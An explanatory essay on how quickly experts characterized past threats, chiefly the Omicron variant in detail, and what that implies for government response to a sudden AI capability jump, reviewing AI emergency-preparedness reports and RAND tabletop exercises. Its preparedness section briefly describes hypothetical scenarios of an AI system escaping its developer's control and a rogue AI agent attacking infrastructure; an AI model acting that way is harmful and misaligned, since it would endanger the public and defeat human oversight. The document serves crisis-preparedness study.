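# How fast experts have characterized new threats, and what that suggests for sudden jumps in AI capability

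## What it means to characterize a threat in days

Suppose an AI company finds that its new system is far better at breaking into computer networks than its last one, and far better than anyone had forecast. The company tells the government, and ministers want an expert judgment within the week to decide whether to restrict the system, warn hospitals and power companies, call other governments, or wait. Experts in other fields have faced the same demand. The usual precedents are the Omicron variant of the coronavirus (2021), the software flaws known as Heartbleed (2014) and Log4Shell (2021), and the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan (2011). How much these cases should reassure a government depends on what the experts had established by the end of the first week and what they were still guessing.

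*Detection* means noticing that something new or abnormal is present. *Characterization* is the larger job of establishing what the threat is, how it works, how widespread it is and how much harm it can do. Stories about experts working fast often present quick detection as if it were quick characterization.

An *AI capability jump* is a sudden, large rise in what an AI system can do, beyond what recent trends led people to expect. Because the definition depends partly on expectations, the same test score can be a jump to people who had forecast slow progress but not to people who had forecast fast progress. A *reference class* is the set of past cases someone uses to form expectations about a new one. Before looking at any evidence about the AI system, an adviser who compares a capability jump with a newly found software flaw will expect a different timetable from one who compares it with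 a nuclear accident.

### Mechanism, exposure, consequence

Characterizing a threat means answering three questions: how it works (*mechanism*), who or what it can affect (*exposure*), and what harm it causes (*consequence*). A hypothetical case shows why experts answer these questions at different times.

On March 3, a dairy fills 40,000 tubs of soft cheese on a production line contaminated with Listeria, a bacterium that can cause blood infections and meningitis. On March 17, a hospital microbiologist sees two Listeria patients from one town in one week, when she would expect perhaps two in a year. She has detected a possible outbreak, but she does not yet know that the cheese is the source.

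Finding the mechanism is a laboratory problem. Technicians grow the bacterium from the patients' blood, read its genome and compare it with bacteria from an unopened tub. This takes a few days and needs very few patients, since one close match can nearly settle the question. More staff and better equipment speed it up.

To estimate exposure, the investigators need delivery records, shop receipts and telephone interviews. They can set an upper limit almost at once, because the dairy knows it filled 40,000 tubs. Finding out how many of those tubs carry the bacterium and who has eaten from them takes longer, because customers have thrown away the packaging and do not remember what they ate two weeks ago.

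The consequences take even longer to characterize, and laboratory work can't shorten the wait. Listeria can take weeks to make a person ill, so many of the eventual patients still feel well when experts give their first briefing. The number of deaths also depends on what the authorities do next. A recall that clears the product from shops on March 21 produces a different outbreak from one that starts on March 28, so experts forecasting deaths also have to predict the recall.

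Once a laboratory has identified the source of an outbreak, experts know how the outbreak works, which is a good reason to order a recall. They still have a poor basis for estimating deaths, though a minister who hears the news may well conclude that they now know how bad the outbreak will be.

In an AI capability jump, mechanism covers what the system can do, how and under what conditions it does it, and whether a second team gets the same result. Testing can answer much of that. Exposure depends on who has access to the system, whether copies have left the company, and which networks or laboratories its abilities could reach. The evidence for exposure is in access logs and inventories of other people's equipment, and the model's testers may have neither. Consequence depends on what users, criminals and defenders do with the new ability, and in the first week most of them have not yet acted.

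### Where the clock starts

How quickly experts characterized a threat depends on when the count starts. Suppose the laboratory matches the patients' bacteria to the cheese on March 22. That is nineteen days after the contaminated production run on March 3, five days after the microbiologist noticed her odd cluster on March 17, three days after her hospital sent its samples to the national laboratory on March 19, and one day after the health ministry issued its first public warning on March 21.

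| The clock starts with | Date | Days until the match |
|---|---|---|
| the first occurrence | March 3 | 19 |
| the first anomaly that someone notices | March 17 | 5 |
| the first data shared | March 19 | 3 |
| the public announcement | March 21 | 1 |

All four figures are correct. The nineteen days include two weeks in which nobody was looking, so they mainly measure surveillance. The three days measure how well the national laboratory works once it has something to work on. The one-day figure makes the response look faster than it was, because the experts had started work well before the public heard anything. But it is the easiest figure for journalists to compute and the one people are most likely to remember.

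For an AI system, these dates can be far apart. A developer may see a strange result during training, spend weeks checking it privately, then give outside evaluators access, and announce the system later still. An outside assessment completed two days after the announcement may therefore rest on a month of earlier work. The end date needs the same care as the start date. A team that answers the mechanism question in three days has completed only part of the characterization.

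### Borrowing from other emergencies

Planning for AI crises has drawn on other fields from the start. RAND, an American nonprofit research organization, used exercises called "The Day After" to study nuclear proliferation, then applied the method to attacks on information systems in the first half of 1995, according to its report *Strategic Information Warfare*. Three decades later, RAND adapted the format to AI.

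In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) drew on a wider range of fields. They wrote when government testing of AI models had barely begun, and they looked to fields whose experts prepare for threats without knowing their exact nature or timing, including counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic preparedness. They proposed placing resident inspectors inside AI companies, as is done at nuclear plants. They also proposed regular interviews with the people closest to the technology, a practice taken from nuclear security and aviation. One of their scenarios is effectively an AI capability jump, in which a company uses its AI system to speed up its own AI research and loses control of the result. Their plan gives the government 48 hours to halt work on the system, secure the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy) and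 bring AI and national security experts together. The government would therefore act on warning signs, before much of the characterization is done.

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, a 2025 report from the Institute for Law & AI, proposed a reserve corps of vetted AI specialists, modeled on the military reserves and with similar job protections, because even the US government's expedited hiring routes routinely take three to six months. The specialists' tasks would include finding the root cause of a failure and assessing an AI system's capabilities quickly enough to predict further attacks.

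These proposals borrow inspectors, reserve lists and drills from older fields. A government could copy all of these institutions without learning whether the experts in those fields reached correct answers within days.

### What officials wanted to know in RAND's exercises

RAND's AI exercises, called Infinite Potential, show what decision-makers ask for in the first days of a crisis. In each two-hour exercise, ten to sixteen people, usually playing the US president's senior security advisers, hear a briefing on a crisis set twelve to eighteen months in the future. They debate what to recommend, then hear a second briefing in which the crisis has developed, usually for the worse. Notetakers record the judgments that the recommendations depended on. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year.

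The scenario closest to a capability jump is Two Moonshots. Players first learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) within twelve months. AGI is a hypothetical AI that could match people at every intellectual task, though experts dispute the definition. A leading American company then claims to have reached AGI itself and asks Washington for support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs. The players had to judge whether the technical claims were true, and they wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Their advice also depended on how much time they thought was left, which in turn depended on how each of them defined AGI. Better testing would not have settled this disagreement, because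 two advisers can accept the same test results and still set different deadlines if they define AGI differently.

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, found that the players' advice depended entirely on who was responsible. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI agent, a program acting outside anyone's control, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. A government cannot mobilize against a country and seek its close cooperation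 in the same week, so a wrong early attribution would have been worse than a late, correct one.

The players did find some measures that made sense whoever was behind the attack, such as hardening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised. But because they didn't know whether more attacks would follow, they moved toward more aggressive responses and toward preventive steps that were themselves disruptive. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes a similar difficulty in seven other games that mixed protest, foreign influence and physical sabotage, where players struggled to attribute the campaign in time for the answer to be useful.

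Players lacked the most basic information about which systems were exposed. Those in Robot Insurgency wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure to disconnect, but used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors instead. European officials lacked the same information in the exercises described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). In each exercise, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France, fifteen to twenty senior officials played a cabinet whose state had backed an AI model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed their systems were, so the players could not decide what to protect first. The players also had no independent way to assess the model and depended on what its developer chose to tell them.

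Those officials also spent time debating whether they had a crisis at all, because nobody had agreed beforehand on what would count as one. A year earlier, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) had reported that there was no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Even when experts characterize a threat well, a cabinet can still fail to act if it has not decided which findings would require a response.

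Questions about consequence tended to be questions of degree. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) drew on ten exercises with 119 participants, in which the accidental release of an AI-designed virus starts a pandemic. Much of the advice depended on whether AI made existing biological threats somewhat worse (a force multiplier) or changed them fundamentally (a game changer). That is hard for an expert to judge in the first week, because it depends on what many different people could do with the technology over years.

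The exercises are limited as evidence about officials, because current or former US government officials filled only 17 of the 50 seats in the four runs of Robot Insurgency. Analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. A more serious limit is that the designers of that scenario chose when the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack, by putting it in the second briefing, one week in. The exercises are therefore decent evidence of what decision-makers want from experts, but they provide no evidence of whether experts could supply it in the time available.

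### A few famous cases

To learn how fast experts characterize new threats, one has to look at real emergencies, and there are few of them. Omicron, Heartbleed, Log4Shell and Fukushima come up often because they are famous. Cases chosen for their fame can show that something is possible, such as a scattered group of laboratories working out a mechanism in a few days. They can also show in detail how an early estimate went wrong and how long the mistake lasted.

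The four cases cannot give a success rate. If experts had done well in three of them, that would not mean they have a 75 percent chance of doing well next time. Calculating a real rate would require a list of every occasion on which experts had to judge a new threat quickly, including the false alarms and the threats that nobody recognized until much later. The four cases were not drawn from such a list. Some are famous because the response went well and others because it went badly, so it is hard to say whether they make experts look better or worse than they usually are. Few people remember an outbreak that investigators trace on the second day and stop on the third, or one that fades out before anyone tests the food that caused it.

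## Omicron: from an odd test result to a named variant, November 2021

On November 26, 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) named a coronavirus variant Omicron, three days after its first genome became public. *Rapid epidemic expansion of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in southern Africa* (Viana, Moyo and colleagues, 2022), the main scientific account of the discovery, gives this three-day figure in its abstract. The figure is accurate, but the work behind the discovery had begun weeks earlier in testing laboratories around Pretoria. When the WHO named the variant, nobody knew how ill it made people.

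### Eight samples, then thirty-two

A wave of infections with Delta, then the dominant variant worldwide, had subsided in South Africa. Between October 10 and November 15, the country reported only 100 to 200 new cases a day, and fewer than 2 percent of tests were positive.

On November 4, Alicia Vermeulen, a junior scientist at the private firm Lancet Laboratories, noticed a positive test that had failed to detect one of the three genes it looks for. According to BusinessTech's *How South African scientists discovered the troubling omicron variant* (2021), her colleagues saw the same anomaly several more times over the next week and told the firm's head of molecular pathology. Medical Xpress (2021) reported 22 odd results in early November, mostly from around Pretoria. It is uncertain whether Vermeulen's first odd result was Omicron, since the earliest specimen that Viana and colleagues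 list as Omicron dates from November 8.

In mid-November, cases began to climb in Tshwane, the municipality that includes Pretoria, first in universities and colleges. More and more positive tests failed to detect the same gene, so the laboratories prioritized those samples for sequencing, which reads a virus's full genetic code. On Friday, November 19, Raquel Viana, Lancet's head of science, had results for eight of them, collected between November 14 and 16. All eight belonged to one lineage that nobody had described before.

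Viana wondered whether something had gone wrong in the process. According to NDTV's *It Was Scary* (2021), she called Daniel Amoako at the National Institute for Communicable Diseases, whose team spent the weekend testing the same eight samples. They also suspected a mistake at first. The South African scientists then sequenced 32 routine samples from several places in Gauteng, the province that includes Pretoria and Johannesburg, and found the new lineage in 29.

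Lancet had picked the eight samples because they looked odd, so they could help explain the oddity but not show how common the variant was. The 32 samples came from ordinary testing, and 29 of them matched, which meant the variant was already widespread in the province. By Tuesday, November 23, the team therefore had the variant's genome, which is a start on understanding its mechanism, and a rough idea of exposure in one province.

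Scientists in Botswana found the same lineage through routine sequencing. Every week, Sikhulile Moyo's laboratory in Gaborone sequenced a random selection of the country's samples, whether or not anything looked odd. On November 17 and 18, it sequenced four genomes from samples taken on November 11 and found a set of mutations it did not recognize. Moyo described what followed in the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Press Conference with Sikhulile Moyo, Roger Shapiro and Joseph Makhema* (2021). His team rechecked the laboratory work, reported to the health ministry on Monday, November 22, and learned that the four people were foreign diplomats who had traveled together. The next morning it uploaded the genomes to GISAID, the database laboratories worldwide use to share virus sequences. South African scientists uploaded six of their own a few hours later,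 and a team in Hong Kong added one that day, according to the Fogarty International Center, a US agency that had funded Moyo's training.

The database had listed the Botswana genomes under an existing lineage, B.1.1.263, which has far fewer mutations. Evolutionary biologists browsing new entries saw that this label had to be wrong, and on November 24 the scientists who maintain the naming system created a new lineage, B.1.1.529. South Africa reported it to WHO the same day and held a hurried press briefing on November 25 because British newspapers already had the story. By then, two laboratories had independently found the same virus. Each had feared an error, but the matching results made that very unlikely.

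### Why one missing gene mattered

A PCR test copies chosen stretches of a virus's genetic material until there is enough to detect. Thermo Fisher's TaqPath test, common in South Africa, looks for three stretches, in the ORF1ab, N and S genes. The S gene codes for the spike, the protein the virus uses to enter human cells. For each stretch, the test contains a probe, a short strand that sticks to it and gives off light as the copies accumulate.

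Omicron's spike lacks two amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, at positions 69 and 70. Each amino acid takes three letters of genetic code, so six letters are missing where the S probe should bind. The S probe fails, but the probes for ORF1ab and N work, so the patient still gets a correct positive result. This pattern is called *S-gene target failure*.

Delta lacks the deletion, apart from a few sporadic strains, so a clear positive with no S signal was rare while Delta caused nearly all infections. The Alpha variant also has the deletion, and laboratories had earlier used S-gene failures to track Alpha. But South African laboratories had not seen Alpha since August, as Josie Everatt of the national institute recalled thinking that weekend, so the most likely explanation other than a new variant did not fit.

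One such failure proves little. *Increased risk of infection with SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1 compared with Delta*, a Dutch study that used the same marker, points out that the S probe tends to be the least sensitive of the three, so it can also fail when a sample contains little virus. The study counted only samples in which the other two genes appeared within 30 rounds of copying, a sign of plenty of virus. In Gauteng, the growing number of failures drew attention.

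Once sequencing had tied the failures to the new lineage, laboratories could track it with PCR results instead of sequencing every sample. A sequencing run took Moyo's laboratory 24 to 36 hours, and no country sequenced more than a fraction of its cases. Laboratories already had PCR results from testing patients, so they only had to count the positives that lacked the S signal. The share lacking it was above two-thirds in Gauteng by November 24 and reached about 90 percent nationally in the week that began on November 21.

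The resulting map was incomplete. TaqPath accounted for only 21 percent of the tests run by South Africa's public laboratory service, and half of those were in Gauteng, according to *How South Africa Used National Cycle Threshold (Ct) Values to Continuously Monitor*, a study of the service's test quality. The Eastern Cape's share of S-gene failures in the two decisive weeks of November is based on two results in one week and four in the next. The marker was also reliable only if no other variants with the same deletion were circulating, so WHO asked for sequencing to confirm it.

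### What the mutations supported

Once virologists had the first full genomes, they could compare the variant with two years of laboratory work on its predecessors. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control's *Threat Assessment Brief* (2021) listed 30 changes, three small deletions and one small insertion in the spike. Fifteen of the changes were in the receptor-binding domain, the part of the spike that attaches to a human cell. Many of the antibodies that block infection do so by binding there, so a change in its shape can weaken their binding.

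Several of the changes were familiar. K417N, which replaces the amino acid lysine (K) with asparagine (N) at position 417, had appeared in Beta along with N501Y. South African scientists had identified Beta in late 2020, and it resists antibodies from infection and vaccination. Viana and colleagues list seven changes in the receptor-binding domain that they expected to interfere with at least three of the four main classes of antibodies. In earlier experiments, five changes had each strengthened the spike's binding to human cells. Three more are next to the site where human enzymes cut the spike before it fuses with a cell, and they probably make the cut easier.

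This was good evidence of the direction of the change. Britain's New and Emerging Respiratory Virus Threats Advisory Group met for an hour on November 25 and judged it highly likely that antibodies from vaccines or earlier infections would work less well against the variant (NERVTAG, 2021). It also thought many of the antibody drugs then in use would probably fail.

NERVTAG considered the virus's spread as well as its genome. Mutations often damage a virus, and Moyo said one would expect so many to produce a "wimpy" one. But this virus was spreading fast in a population with a lot of immunity. A survey from October to December found antibodies in more than 70 percent of people in Gauteng. The growth showed that the virus was viable, and the mutations could explain why it was able to infect people who had already had COVID-19 or a vaccine.

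Neither kind of evidence showed how large the escape would be. Laboratories had mostly measured mutations one at a time or in small groups, and nobody had measured this combination. Two mutations that each weaken an antibody fivefold might together weaken it twenty-five-fold, or little more than fivefold if both disturb the same contact point. A person's blood also contains many different antibodies, some of which bind to parts of the spike that had not changed. T cells, immune cells that attack infected cells, also do much to prevent severe illness, and a preliminary analysis suggested that more than 70 percent of the spike fragments that the immune system recognizes were intact. Governments therefore could not work out from a list of mutations how many vaccinated people would end up in hospital.

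The cause of the growth was also unclear. A variant can spread quickly because it passes more easily between people in general or because it evades existing immunity, and in Gauteng the two would have looked alike. *Enhancing Readiness for Omicron (B.1.1.529)*, a WHO technical brief issued on November 30, 2021, still listed the cause among the main uncertainties. The low number of cases at the start made comparison with Delta harder. Penny Moore, a virologist in Johannesburg, said in Scientific American's *Heavily Mutated Omicron Variant Puts Scientists on Alert* that it was unclear whether the variant spread more easily, because South Africa had so few cases at the time.

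To measure immune escape, laboratories had to grow the virus, or build a harmless stand-in carrying its spike, and mix it with blood from vaccinated people. NERVTAG expected the first results in about two weeks. The group said it had too little data to comment on severity. Most known patients were young adults, who rarely become very ill with any variant, and people who need hospital care usually need it a week or more after infection.

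### Counting the days

The table counts the days to WHO's designation on November 26 from six starting points.

| The clock starts with | Date | Days until the designation |
|---|---|---|
| the estimated common ancestor of the sampled viruses | about October 9 | 48 |
| the first odd test result that someone noticed | November 4 | 22 |
| the earliest known specimen | November 8 | 18 |
| the first sequencing result in South Africa | November 19 | 7 |
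| the first uploaded genome | November 23 | 3 |
| South Africa's report to WHO | November 24 | 2 |

The October date is an estimate. Viana and colleagues compared 553 genomes and worked backward from the rate at which the virus accumulates mutations to get a range of September 30 to October 20. The variant had therefore probably circulated for about a month before anyone took a sample later found to contain it.

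WHO's announcement dated the earliest specimen to November 9, while ECDC's brief gave November 11 for Botswana and November 14 for South Africa. As laboratories tested older samples, the earliest known date moved back, which made the official response look slower than it had at the time.

Of the 18 days between the earliest specimen and the variant's naming, 11 passed before Viana had her first sequences. Researchers spent the next four ruling out an error and checking whether the variant had spread beyond one cluster of patients. Only the last three involved international databases, naming committees and WHO. A government that wanted to respond sooner to the next variant would have gained most by sequencing odd test results earlier.

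### What WHO said it knew

WHO can label a variant a *variant of concern* without evidence that it causes more severe disease. Under the definition in WHO's *Classification of Omicron (B.1.1.529)* (2021), a variant qualifies if it has suspicious genetic changes, is spreading significantly, and has been shown, by comparison, to spread more easily, worsen the pattern of the epidemic, cause more severe disease, or make vaccines, treatments, tests or public health measures less effective. WHO classified Omicron as a variant of concern on the ground that it had worsened the pattern of the epidemic.

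The announcement cited modest evidence. Infections in South Africa had risen steeply as the variant appeared, and case numbers seemed to be increasing in almost every province. S-gene failures were climbing faster than in previous surges, which suggested that the variant had an advantage over others. Preliminary evidence pointed to a higher risk of reinfection. PCR tests still detected the variant. The announcement contained no findings on severity or how well vaccines protected people. The day before, Maria Van Kerkhove, WHO's technical lead on COVID-19, had said that scientists had fewer than 100 complete genomes to study, according to CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease center.

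Britain's Variant Technical Group had much the same data but was more cautious. As of November 25, it classed B.1.1.529 as a variant under investigation, one step below a variant of concern, because nobody had yet confirmed a change in how the virus behaved. The two bodies disagreed mainly about how much proof the higher label required.

On November 28, two days after the designation, WHO reported in its *Update on Omicron* (2021) that it was not yet clear whether Omicron spread more easily than Delta or caused worse disease. Hospital admissions in South Africa were rising, but the growing number of infections would have raised them even if the variant had been no more severe.

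### Closing the borders

Israel and the United Kingdom began to bar flights from South Africa and other affected countries on November 25, before the variant was named. Within days, more than fifty countries had new travel restrictions. Starting November 29, the United States limited travel from South Africa and seven of its neighbors. Secretary of State Antony Blinken praised South Africa's openness and defended the limits as a way to protect public health while scientists studied the variant.

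The case for acting early held even if the variant turned out to be mild. NERVTAG could not rule out a wave large enough to overwhelm British hospitals, just before winter and possibly alongside influenza. It called for "early and robust actions" to keep the variant out, and for faster booster vaccinations. The main benefit of restrictions was delay. If cases double every three days, roughly as they did in Botswana, and a ban stops nine in ten infected travelers, the country starts with a tenth as many infections. The outbreak then needs log₂ 10, or about 3.3, extra doublings to reach the same size. That takes about ten days, which is most of the wait for the first antibody results.

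But a ban does nothing about infections already inside the country. Belgium's first known patient had returned from Egypt on November 11, and Dutch laboratories later found the variant in samples from November 19 and 23. By December 1, according to the first update of ECDC's *Threat Assessment Brief* (2021), 27 countries had confirmed 352 cases, and the variant had spread between people within several European countries. Most of the patients had been in southern Africa, the region the bans targeted, but health authorities were looking hardest among those travelers, so the figure exaggerates their share. The restrictions could at best have delayed the variant's spread by some days.

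South African officials, including the health minister, Joe Phaahla, called the bans unjustified and contrary to WHO's advice. On November 26, WHO had asked countries for sequencing, data sharing and field investigations, but had not asked them to close their borders. The bans began at the start of South Africa's summer holiday season, after its economy had shrunk in 2020 by the most in at least 27 years. They applied to the countries that had found the variant, although nobody knew where it had arisen. Viana and colleagues warned that its early spread from Gauteng did not show that it had originated there.

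The scientists worried most about the next variant. Amoako received angry messages telling him to stop looking. Wolfgang Preiser, a virologist at Stellenbosch University who also got hate mail, feared that other countries would hide such findings or not search for them at all. That would hamper later attempts at fast characterization, because ministers abroad had relied in November on genomes from laboratories that were free to publish them.

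The bans also threatened the current investigation in Botswana. Moyo said on December 3 that, with fewer flights arriving, his laboratory might run out of sequencing chemicals just as rising infections required it to sequence at least three times as many samples.

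## Omicron: what the next four weeks showed about spread, immunity and severity

When WHO named Omicron on November 26, 2021, nobody had measured how fast it spread, how well it evaded immunity or how ill it made people. Scientists measured all three over the next four weeks, roughly in that order, with severity last because hospital admissions lag behind infections.

### How fast it spread

In Gauteng, fewer than 1 percent of tests were positive in the week that began on October 31. The share rose to 16 percent three weeks later and 35 percent the week after that. By December 9, according to Viana and colleagues, South Africa was reporting more than 22,000 cases a day, 84 percent of its previous wave's peak.

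Epidemiologists usually express such growth as a doubling time. If infections grow at a constant rate r per day, N₀ infections become N₀eʳᵗ after t days. The number has doubled when eʳᵗ = 2, so the doubling time is (ln 2)/r, or about 0.69/r. A rate of 0.137 per day gives a doubling time of 5.1 days.

Viana and colleagues got that rate from virus genomes. Genomes provide evidence of growth separate from case counts, which also rise when more people get tested. In a fast-growing epidemic, most branches of the virus's family tree split off near the root within a short time, and the mutations that separate the samples show how short that time was.

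They made three estimates of the doubling time from data through December 11. The first was 5.1 days (95 percent range 4.0 to 7.0), using 553 genomes from South Africa and Botswana, and the second was 2.8 days (2.1 to 4.2), using only the 277 genomes from Gauteng. A second model, run on 552 of the genomes from both countries, gave 3.9 days (3.5 to 4.3).

The first two figures differ because they describe different places. Omicron spread rapidly in Gauteng, while the larger set of genomes averages that epidemic with slower or later ones elsewhere. The third figure differs because the second model, unlike the first, lets the share of infections that laboratories sequence change over time. Laboratories sequenced few samples before they discovered the variant and many afterward. The second model also needs an assumption about how long people stay infectious, and changing that from 7 days to 14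 lowered its estimate from 4.4 days to 3.5.

Small differences in doubling time compound quickly. After 30 days, 100 infections become about 5,900 at a doubling time of 5.1 days, 20,700 at 3.9 days and 168,000 at 2.8 days. All three estimates indicated that Omicron was spreading fast, but a hospital planner would have needed to prepare very different numbers of beds for January depending on which one was right.

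In *Rapid increase in Omicron infections in England during December 2021*, Elliott, Bodinier and colleagues used a survey that tests a random sample of the public, so their results did not depend on who chose to get tested. Among almost 100,000 participants between late November and mid-December, they found that Omicron infections were growing rapidly nationally, and particularly in London.

### Two explanations for the same growth

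Viana and colleagues estimated from 805 sequences collected in Gauteng between September 1 and December 1 that Omicron's growth rate was 0.24 per day higher than Delta's. Over a week, that difference multiplies the ratio of Omicron to Delta cases by e^(0.24 × 7), or 5.4, with a range of 3.1 to 10.1. They warned that their estimate might be too high, because laboratories had sought out samples with the missing S gene and because a few superspreading events can dominate when cases are rare.

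Even a perfect estimate of how fast Omicron was spreading would not have shown whether it was more contagious or better at evading immunity. If 80 percent of a population has immunity that blocks 90 percent of Delta infections, the effectively susceptible share is the 20 percent without immunity plus a tenth of the others, or 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.28. If the same immunity blocks only 40 percent of infections with a new variant, the share rises to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.68. Each infected person then infects 2.4 times as many others, although the virus is no more contagious to someone without immunity. A variant that was inherently 2.4 times as contagious as Delta, with no immune escape, would produce the same curve.

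Viana and colleagues worked through this problem with the South African data. In October, each Delta infection led to about 0.8 new ones. Omicron had a growth advantage of 0.24 per day, which adds about 1.25 new infections over the average 5.2 days between one infection and the next. Each Omicron infection therefore led to about 2.05 new ones, or 2.5 times as many as Delta.

Immune escape could account for that factor of 2.5 only if enough people were immune to Delta. If 40 percent were, a variant that escaped all immunity would raise the susceptible share only from 60 to 100 percent, a factor of 1.7, so Omicron would also have to be more contagious. If 60 percent were immune, nearly complete escape would be just enough, and if 80 percent were, Omicron would have to escape only about 40 percent of the protection. Antibody surveys and vaccination records suggested that more than 60 percent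 of people were immune, and the team concluded that partial immune escape was a major driver. They could not determine whether Omicron was inherently more or less contagious than Delta.

This uncertainty mattered for hospitals because a variant that spreads mainly through immune escape infects many people whose remaining immunity protects them from severe illness. The same number of infections then leads to fewer admissions.

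### Reinfections in the test records

The first direct evidence of immune escape came from South Africa's national record of positive tests. On December 2, six days after WHO named the variant, Juliet Pulliam of Stellenbosch University and her colleagues posted a preliminary analysis of tests up to November 27. It covered 35,670 suspected reinfections among almost 2.8 million people. They published the final version in March as *Increased risk of SARS-CoV-2 reinfection associated with emergence of Omicron* (Pulliam, van Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2022).

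The researchers counted a suspected reinfection whenever someone tested positive at least 90 days after their last positive test. Suspected reinfections rise in any new wave because more virus is circulating and more people have an earlier infection on record. The researchers therefore estimated how many to expect if the virus had not changed. Their model assumed that a previously infected person's daily risk stays proportional to the number of recent cases. They fitted it to the earlier waves and projected it forward. Reinfections during the Delta wave stayed within the projected range. From early November 2021, the seven-day average reached the top of the range, and many daily counts were far above it.

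A second method compared the risk of reinfection with the risk of a first infection. The ratio was 0.15 in the first wave, 0.12 in the Beta wave and 0.09 in the Delta wave. From November 1 it rose to 0.25, and it averaged 0.27 in the Omicron wave. These figures come from the final version, whose data ran to January 31, 2022, and included 105,323 people with at least two suspected infections. The final data still supported the December finding, as did studies in Britain and Qatar.

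The team was fast because it had already built the method for earlier variants. It had found no sign that Beta evaded immunity in the population and had recommended that monitoring continue, so in November it only needed new data. But the method was meant to detect a change in risk and could not measure its size precisely. Nobody had sequenced the suspected reinfections to confirm them, and changes in who got tested could have affected the numbers. The analysis also covered only immunity from infection, so it did not show how well vaccines would work.

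Two weeks later, Ferguson, Ghani and colleagues (2021) estimated the size of the effect in England in *Report 49*, published on December 16 for the British government's scientific advisers. They analyzed confirmed cases in people without recent foreign travel, using samples taken up to December 11. After adjusting for age, vaccination, region and other factors, *Report 49* put the risk of reinfection with Omicron at 5.41 times the risk with Delta (4.87 to 6.00). The team inferred that an earlier infection might give as little as 19 percent protection against Omicron. If an earlier infection prevented 85 percent of Delta infections, 15 percent of the risk remained, and 5.41 times that is 81 percent, which leaves 19 percent protection.

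### Antibodies in the laboratory

The first laboratory results arrived on December 7, after close to the two-week wait that Britain's advisers had expected. In a neutralization test, scientists mix virus with increasingly diluted blood plasma and find the highest dilution that still blocks half of the infection. If plasma works against the original virus at a dilution of 1 in 2,000 but against Omicron only at 1 in 100, neutralization has fallen 20-fold.

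Alex Sigal's laboratory at the Africa Health Research Institute in Durban tested blood from 12 people vaccinated with the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine and found a 41-fold drop in neutralization of Omicron. Mishra and Erman, in *Study Pfizer vaccine only partially protects vs Omicron*, reported that Sigal expected to adjust the figure after more experiments. By December 17, his group had tested 19 people and revised the drop to 22-fold, with a range of 16 to 30 that excluded the original figure (Cele, Jackson and colleagues, 2021, *SARS-CoV-2 Omicron has extensive but incomplete escape of Pfizer BNT162b2 elicited neutralization*).

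Other laboratories published at almost the same time, as CIDRAP's *Multiple early studies find notable Omicron vaccine evasion* described on December 8.

| Date | Laboratory | Blood tested | Omicron compared with | Fold drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 7 | Sigal, Durban | two Pfizer doses, some also infected | original virus | 41 |
| December 7 | Karolinska Institute, Sweden | random donors | earlier virus | 7 |
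| December 7 | Karolinska Institute, Sweden | people with an earlier infection | earlier virus | 5 |
| December 8 | Ciesek, Frankfurt | three Pfizer doses | Delta | 37 |
| December 8 | Pfizer and BioNTech | two Pfizer doses | original virus | more than 25 |
| December 17 | Sigal, revised | two Pfizer doses, some also infected | original virus | 22 |
| January 18 | Pfizer and BioNTech, final | two Pfizer doses | original virus | 23 or 61, depending on the test |

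The laboratories were measuring different things, so the spread from 5 to 41 is less of a disagreement than it looks. They used blood from people with different histories and did not all compare Omicron with the same virus. Some worked with live virus, while Pfizer and BioNTech used a pseudovirus, a harmless virus that carries the coronavirus spike.

The companies' final results show how much the method matters. Muik, Lui and colleagues (2022), in *Neutralization of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron by BNT162b2 mRNA vaccine–elicited human sera*, studied 51 people and found a 22.8-fold drop with pseudovirus but a 61.3-fold drop with live virus. The average readings against Omicron were almost the same in the two tests (7 and 6), but the readings against the original virus were 160 and 368, so most of the gap between the two ratios came from the original virus readings. Most of the blood samples taken after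 two doses showed no measurable effect on Omicron. The team recorded such samples as half of the lowest detectable value, so the reported drop partly depends on the test's sensitivity.

All the laboratories found that Omicron largely but not completely evaded antibodies. On December 8, Pfizer (2021) announced that antibodies after a third dose neutralized Omicron about as well as antibodies after two doses had neutralized the original virus, with readings of 154 and 155. The final pseudovirus results confirmed this, with readings of 164 and 160, although with live virus the boosted level against Omicron was 3.4 times lower than the two-dose level against the original.

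A fold drop does not tell a minister how many people will fall ill. To translate it, Cele and colleagues used a formula that earlier researchers had fitted to vaccine trials:

protection = 1 / (1 + e^(−3(x − x₅₀)))

Here x is the logarithm (base 10) of a person's antibody level relative to the average in people who have recovered from COVID-19, and x₅₀ is the value of x at which protection is 50 percent. The team then averaged the result over the variation between people. Two Pfizer doses gave an average antibody level of 2.4, which a 22-fold drop reduces to 0.11. That is below the 0.2 needed for 50 percent protection against symptomatic illness but well above the 0.03 needed for the same protection against severe disease. For people who had been vaccinated but never infected, the team predicted 35 percent protection against symptoms (20 to 50) and 77 percent against severe disease (42 to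 93).

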